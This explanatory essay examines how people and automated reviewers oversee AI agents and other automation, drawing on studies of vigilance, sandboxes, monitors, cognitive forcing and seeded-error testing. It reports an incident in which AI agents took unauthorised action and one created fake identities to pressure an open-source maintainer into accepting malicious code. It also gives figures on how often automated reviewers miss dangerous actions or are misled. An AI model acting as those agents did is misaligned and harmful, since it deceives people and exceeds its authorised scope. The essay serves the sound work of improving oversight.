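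Their position paper relies on other people's studies, some of them preliminary, and on users' own reports. The evidence of lasting skill loss is mixed, as the conflicting results from colonoscopy show, so it is too early to say that overseeing AI generally makes people worse at overseeing it. There is much better support for the weaker claim that many current arrangements do little to help people stay competent and attentive.

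Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often as part of a long plan. Whether people learn to supervise well also depends on what they get feedback about. They may adapt in the wrong way, as the Tesla drivers did when they learned to satisfy the car's reminders.

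In the summer of 2026, human vigilance did stop an AI agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a cybersecurity challenge and access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press one of the people who maintain the project to approve it. The maintainer refused. Someone else who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

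In its investigation, AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warned that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The maintainer's refusal shows that a careful reviewer can defeat even deliberate deception, but not how often this would happen, because another maintainer might have been busier or more trusting.

The maintainer also had more reason to be suspicious than most people who supervise AI, because open-source maintainers receive code from strangers. An engineer who has approved hundreds of good changes from her company's own AI system has learned to expect the next one to be good.

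AISI's account of its own part in the incident resembles drift. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In Rasmussen's terms, though, the accident boundary moved towards the practice, which had not changed. A team can follow last year's procedure exactly and still become less safe, because the procedure was designed for a weaker model.

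### Where discipline lasts

Some organisations have worked carefully for decades under dangerous conditions. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, among them US Navy aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system. Serious accidents on the carriers were rare for such dangerous work, even though aircraft landed on a short, crowded deck and the young crew changed constantly. The researchers attributed this to continual training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let the person who knew most make the decision, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe.

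*The Arrogance of Optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1995) describes a seaman on an aircraft carrier who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a commendation in a formal ceremony. His report exposed his own mistake and disrupted the whole ship's work, but everyone could see that the commanders still wanted such reports. Former case managers at naviHealth, by contrast, said their managers questioned them when they repeatedly disagreed with the algorithm.

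This research mostly adds to the accounts of drift by describing what it takes to resist it. An aircraft carrier has enough people for overlapping checks, time for training, and commanders who accept delays. It also faces less pressure to cut costs than a company with competitors. Kahn and colleagues recommend applying the principles of high-reliability organisations to AI, and note that such controls are based on the premise that we can change people's working conditions but not human nature. On this view, discipline can last, but it depends on the organisation's daily practices as well as the character of its staff.

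There is reason to be cautious about copying these organisations. The researchers chose them for their good records, and without a comparison with less reliable organisations it is hard to tell which of their practices mattered. The Vincennes belonged to the same navy as the carriers. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan also described a history of dangerous near misses in the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. An organisation can therefore look highly reliable partly because it has been lucky, or because outsiders have not heard about its close calls.

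Carrier crews also get prompt feedback, which many reviewers of AI systems lack. An officer grades every landing, and the pilot hears the grade soon afterwards. A reviewer who approves a machine's decisions may not learn for months, if ever, that one of them was wrong. More time and protection from blame would make it easier for her to check carefully, but she would still have no regular way of finding out what she had missed.

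## What can replace a call for vigilance

Safety engineers rank ways to control a hazard in a "hierarchy of controls". The best option is to eliminate the hazard, and the next best is to substitute something less dangerous. Engineering controls, such as a guard that keeps hands out of a machine, rank third. Administrative controls, which include warnings, training and rest breaks, rank fourth, and protective equipment such as gloves ranks last. A call for vigilance is an administrative control, so it ranks near the bottom.

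Controls near the top of this order are preferred because they depend less on how people behave on a given day. A machine guard protects a tired worker as well as an alert one, but a warning sign helps only those who read and follow it every time. The ranking rests mainly on such reasoning and on practical experience. No experiment seems to have compared all its levels for people who supervise automation.

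Partial comparisons mostly suggest that changing the system or the task works better than telling people to be vigilant. On Volvo's test track, some drivers crashed despite training and reminders, but none did when the car issued a take-over request. In medicine, according to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), techniques that make clinicians think at the moment of decision have improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias. Hossain and colleagues tested two kinds of control on AI agents. Even with the best approval prompt, people approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. An automatic gate cut the share of attacks that made one agent do something forbidden from 43.3% to 5.0%. These percentages come from different tests, so they can be compared only roughly.

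A control near the top of the ranking can still fail. The Royal Majesty's external alarm was an engineering control, but it was useless because the installer had not connected it. Eliminating the automation also has a drawback, because a person must then do its work. Skitka's students who worked without an aid missed far fewer of the events that the aid failed to announce, but they got fewer of the 100 events right overall.

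### Limiting what the machine can do

Taking away a machine's ability to do serious damage comes closest to eliminating the hazard. Developers of AI agents do this with a sandbox, an environment in which a program can reach only certain files and usually cannot use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example from the AI company OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, where they needed nobody's approval.

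Developers can also make actions reversible. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, can edit files inside a project without asking for permission when it is in "auto mode". Programmers can inspect these edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.

Making decisions reversible lowers L in the decision rule, the loss that a check avoids. Suppose the insurer holds each decision for a day before sending it, and an error caught that day takes 60 minutes to correct instead of 1,200. If the insurer would find the error that day even without a check, then at a 1% error rate a check takes three minutes and saves only 0.36 on average, so the insurer can sensibly accept drafts without one. But reversibility helps only if somebody notices the error in time, and some actions can't be reversed, such as a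 leak of confidential data that a stranger has already copied.

Limits also get in the way of useful work. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. People loosen limits that frustrate them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it can write. A limit therefore has to leave room for ordinary work, or people will switch it off.

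### Making failures visible

When designers cannot prevent a machine from failing, they can at least add a test or an alarm that makes the failure obvious. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this for AI agents. It records what an agent does, without relying on the agent's own account, and tracks which files the agent made from which others. For example, suppose a user has told the agent to send an auditor only totals. If the agent requests permission to send report.csv, the monitor can detect that the file contains raw invoice rows and compare this with the user's instruction.

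The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on five of 120 legitimate actions. Used as an automatic gate, it reduced successful attacks from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. It also blocked some legitimate work, and each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

The monitor's success depended on how complete its records were. Of 80 violations that nobody could recognise from a single step, it found 69 with its full record and only 16 without the history of earlier steps. With some records missing, it found 51, and blocking every uncertain action then reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. An organisation that buys such a monitor without connecting it to all the agent's tools may get many interruptions and still miss violations.

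False alarms would also be a problem if every alarm went to a person, as they are with alarms for rare equipment faults. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, only about one alarm in 48 would be genuine. It can be better to block the action and let the agent look for another way to do the task, so that after a false alarm the agent retries and no person has to review it.

### Fewer and better-chosen requests

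Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides direct evidence that people overlook dangerous requests among routine ones. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

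The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. But even if people were three times as careful with their own work, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Some of the drop may instead be because testers who click through prompts quickly are probably also more likely to reach the fiftieth.

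The obvious remedy is to ask people to review fewer requests and to choose those requests better. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. A filter sends 20 to a reviewer, including four of the dangerous ones, and approves the rest. Dangerous requests now make up 20% of what she reviews instead of 0.5%, which should make them easier to detect. At a minute each, the review takes 20 minutes instead of almost 17 hours. But the filter approves the fifth dangerous request, so this is safer only if she would have missed more than one of the five when reviewing all 1,000.

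People seem to engage more with some requests than with others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The higher rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so it does not show that they would notice a dangerous step.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together, which makes it easier to see how the actions relate. This approach suits reversible work best, because the agent has already acted by the time the user sees the batch. A batch can also grow too large to read, as with the larger pull requests that overworked reviewers silently approved.

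### Automated reviewers and their errors

Developers have begun to replace many permission prompts with a second AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. At OpenAI, this made sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often. In an illustrative example by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 actions that needed to leave the sandbox and blocked seven. The agent then found another way to proceed in four of the blocked cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

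Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything that looks suspicious, and the model then reasons more carefully about what the filter flagged. Anthropic found that the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% but, in a set of real cases, raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Like a person watching for rare signals, the reviewer can avoid false alarms by requiring more evidence, but it then misses more of the actions it should catch.

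The two companies have published these miss rates:

| Developer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with testers | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 9.7% |
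| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic attacks through hidden instructions, three main types | 0.7% |

The rates do not show which reviewer is better, because the tests differ. The first test is the most realistic, but it has only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The last rate is low partly because it excludes some types of attack, and it rises to 9.8% when they are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not very serious.

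In the study with testers, the automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did, but people did not make up for its misses. Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15%). Requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

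An automated reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if both come from the same developer and were trained on similar data. Their agreement would then be little evidence that either is right, as with the two position readings on the Royal Majesty. Anthropic reduces one form of this dependence by showing the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve a command.

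Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request) without meaning that the agent may overwrite the project's history. She knows better than the reviewer what she meant, so a reviewer that is unsure about consent could ask her whether she agreed to that specific action instead of showing her a command.

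Evidence from ordinary use is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that attackers in tests could mislead their reviewer, and that it would not reliably stop an agent that was hiding its intentions. The reviewer also never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if those people have better conditions for reviewing than the testers had.

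### Showing confidence or giving information

A person who knows a machine's overall reliability knows how often it will be wrong, but not when. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a display of the machine's current confidence would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence.

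Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The display seems to have helped them decide case by case, which a reminder beside every instruction cannot do.

Suppose a machine is 90% reliable overall. It reports high confidence in 80 of every 100 cases and is right in 98% of those, and it reports low confidence in the other 20 and is right in 58%. A reviewer who checks only the low-confidence cases will examine, on average, 8.4 of the 10 errors in every 100 cases. If the machine were equally reliable at both levels of confidence, she would examine only two. The developer therefore has to show that the machine's confidence tracks its accuracy in the kind of work the reviewer does.

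Confidence displays do not always help. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who were shown an AI system's confidence when it was uncertain did not perform significantly better than people who saw only its explanation. The pilots had the advantage of feeling how the aircraft responded to their actions, while participants in this experiment had to judge the advice without seeing any consequences.

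Another option is to give people information and let them decide what to do. One simulation of in-flight icing compared nine pilots with no aid, nine with a display of the icing condition and nine with a display of commands for responding to it. Both displays improved performance when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave commands.

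A pilot who has to choose her own response has more reason to consider whether the display makes sense, though it can still mislead her. She also loses some of the help of an accurate command, which matters when she has only seconds to act. Reviewers of AI output usually have more time. For example, a system could show a lawyer the relevant clauses of a contract before giving its conclusion, so that she has to read them to reach her own.

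### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Some designs go further and make people think before they can accept advice, an approach called cognitive forcing. A doctor might have to record her own diagnosis before the software displays one, or wait half a minute for it while she considers the case. Unlike a general instruction to be careful, these steps come up in every decision and are hard to skip unnoticed.

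Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 online participants. The task was to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In one forcing design, people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

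The forcing designs reduced over-reliance without improving results overall:

| Average result | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient and best replacement, all pictures | 17% | 35% | 33% |

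People in the forcing conditions did better when the AI was wrong, but they must have done worse when it was right. Since one suggestion in four was wrong, the figures imply that they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was correct, compared with about 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. They rejected more bad advice and apparently some good advice too. That can be worthwhile if accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice, but it doesn't mean people got better at telling the two apart.

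The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no evidence that recording an answer first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who most enjoy demanding mental work seemed to benefit more when they had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right. When the AI was wrong, their success at finding the ingredient alone rose from 8% to 29%, and people who enjoy such work less improved nearly as much, from 9% to 26%.

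*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two further studies, in which people looked for the shortest route through a network or corrected short texts. They relied less on incorrect suggestions when the aid explained its suggestions only partially and left some of the reasoning to them.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a trial with a less encouraging result, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. In it, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. One in eight mentioned the decline unprompted, and three in eight reported it when the researchers asked.

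One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the system's answer. According to Neely, this did not improve performance. In the last block, that group was correct 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the system's answer first. The system was always wrong in that block, so physicians could be correct only by overriding it. Both groups did so in more than half of cases, but far less often than they should have.

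The two results need not conflict. Deciding first can protect a person's own judgement but cannot improve it. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the pictures on which the AI was wrong, so deciding first had a good deal of knowledge to protect. In the last block of the medical trial, the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues. This may have left physicians with weak first answers that they readily gave up, though that is a guess. With only 48 physicians, the 13-point gap may also be partly chance, so it is better evidence that forcing can fail than that it does harm.

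The medical trial deserves weight because the participants were physicians doing a medical task, although 38% were still in training and the system failed more abruptly than most would in practice. Before relying on recording a diagnosis first to protect its patients, a hospital would need to test the procedure with its own doctors and count both the correct advice they reject and the wrong advice they accept.

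Cognitive forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 cases adds 50 minutes to the day, and making a reviewer complete every case herself removes most of the reason for having the machine. An organisation can limit the added time by requiring reviewers to answer independently only on cases where an error would be serious, or on a random sample.

### Returning the task to the person

Automated systems could also return tasks to people at intervals, which keeps them in practice and makes them look at the evidence again. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in a flight simulation in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants steered and managed fuel over three 30-minute sessions while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Some participants temporarily took back the engine task before it was automated again.

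The researchers tried two ways of choosing when to return the task to the operator. Model-based allocation returns it when a model of the operator predicts that this will help, while performance-based allocation returns it when the operator's monitoring has become poor. Both improved monitoring of the automation. Unlike variable reliability, which also keeps people alert, returning the task does not require a machine that sometimes performs badly.

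Performance-based allocation is harder to use at work because a manager has to know how well a person is monitoring, and real failures are too rare for her to judge. A fixed schedule avoids that problem. The insurance reviewer could decide two random claims a day without seeing the machine's draft. If each takes 20 minutes, she would spend 40 minutes a day on them. The insurer could also compare her independent decisions with the machine's drafts to help estimate how often the drafts are wrong.

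Returning the task to people is less useful when they cannot do it well or when practising on real cases is dangerous. A person also needs time to understand the current situation before taking over, as Bainbridge observed of control-room operators. For some jobs, it is better to practise on a simulator or past cases.

All of these methods take time, and people who have to meet an output target can easily run out of it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists four conditions for clinicians' oversight to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. The commentary is an argument, and there is little direct evidence of how many more errors people catch when their employer protects time for review.

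An employer can at least calculate how much review is possible. If the pharmacist who needs five hours to compare 150 orders has only two, she can compare 60. Choosing those 60 by risk would be more honest than requiring 150 signatures. More time does not guarantee good review, since participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments followed wrong answers about as often without time pressure as with it. But someone with only a few seconds cannot do a check that takes minutes. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny, and scheduling breaks and rotations between tasks.

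### Measuring detection with seeded errors

An organisation that adopts any of these methods needs to know whether its reviewers then catch more errors. It can find out by placing known mistakes in the work stream (seeding errors) and counting how many the reviewers catch. Neely suggests this test for any executive who reports human oversight as a control.

Airports have long done something similar. Security screeners examine X-ray images of bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. Software called threat image projection occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of an ordinary bag. Whether the screener reports the threat or misses it, a message then informs her that it was a test. The airport can measure how well she detects threats, and she gets prompt feedback, which she almost never gets with real weapons. The inserted images also make threats less rare,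 which should make her less likely to miss a real one.

Suppose an insurer seeds 40 errors over a month and its reviewers catch 24, or 60%. This estimate is uncertain because another 40 seeds would probably give a somewhat different result. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.077

and 1.96 times that is about 0.15, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 45% to 75%. The insurer can be fairly sure that its reviewers miss at least a quarter of errors like these, but it cannot say whether they catch half or two thirds. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many seeds.

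The result also helps to estimate how many real errors got through. If the reviewers found 30 real errors in the same month, a detection rate of 60% implies that there were about 50, so about 20 went out to customers. At the ends of the interval, that number would be about 10 or 37. An override rate alone cannot show this. Reviewers who catch 90% of a good machine's errors can have the same override rate as reviewers who catch 9% of a bad one's, but out of 40 seeds the first group would catch about 36 and the second about four.

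These estimates are accurate only if the seeds are as hard to find as the machine's real errors. Reviewers who catch an obvious typing mistake may still overlook a missing exception in a contract. Using the machine's own past errors makes the seeds more realistic, but it leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. The insurer could add some harder seeds by having specialists examine a random sample of accepted drafts in depth.

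Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. They might notice that seeded claims use the same few customer names, arrive on Monday mornings or contain a kind of mistake the machine never makes. Suppose they report 24 of the 40 seeds, but recognised 10 of those 24 this way. They caught only 14 of the other 30, so their real detection rate is about 47%, not 60%. They may even start looking for the marks of a seed instead of checking the work, and then the measured rate can rise while real errors become more likely to get through.

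The insurer can make this harder by using new seeds, having several people write them and placing them at random. It can also compare how often reviewers catch new and reused seeds. A much higher rate for the reused seeds would suggest that people remember them. It would also help to compare the results with real errors discovered later, though that may take months.

Seeded errors also need careful handling, because one that a reviewer misses can become a real error. The insurer has to keep a list of them and remove every missed one before a decision reaches a customer. In Anthropic's study with testers, approving the prompt did no damage because only its text was dangerous. A hospital that can't be certain of intercepting a false prescription should test its staff on simulated orders.

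Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seed could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may use the results to judge individuals. A reviewer who loses pay for each missed seed has a reason to memorise the seeds or to reject far too many outputs. The insurer therefore also has to count rejections of correct drafts, and it will learn more if it uses the results to examine working conditions. It could compare detection rates between a month with 50 cases a day and one with 100. With 40 seeds in each month, though, only a difference of more than about 20 percentage points would stand out from chance.
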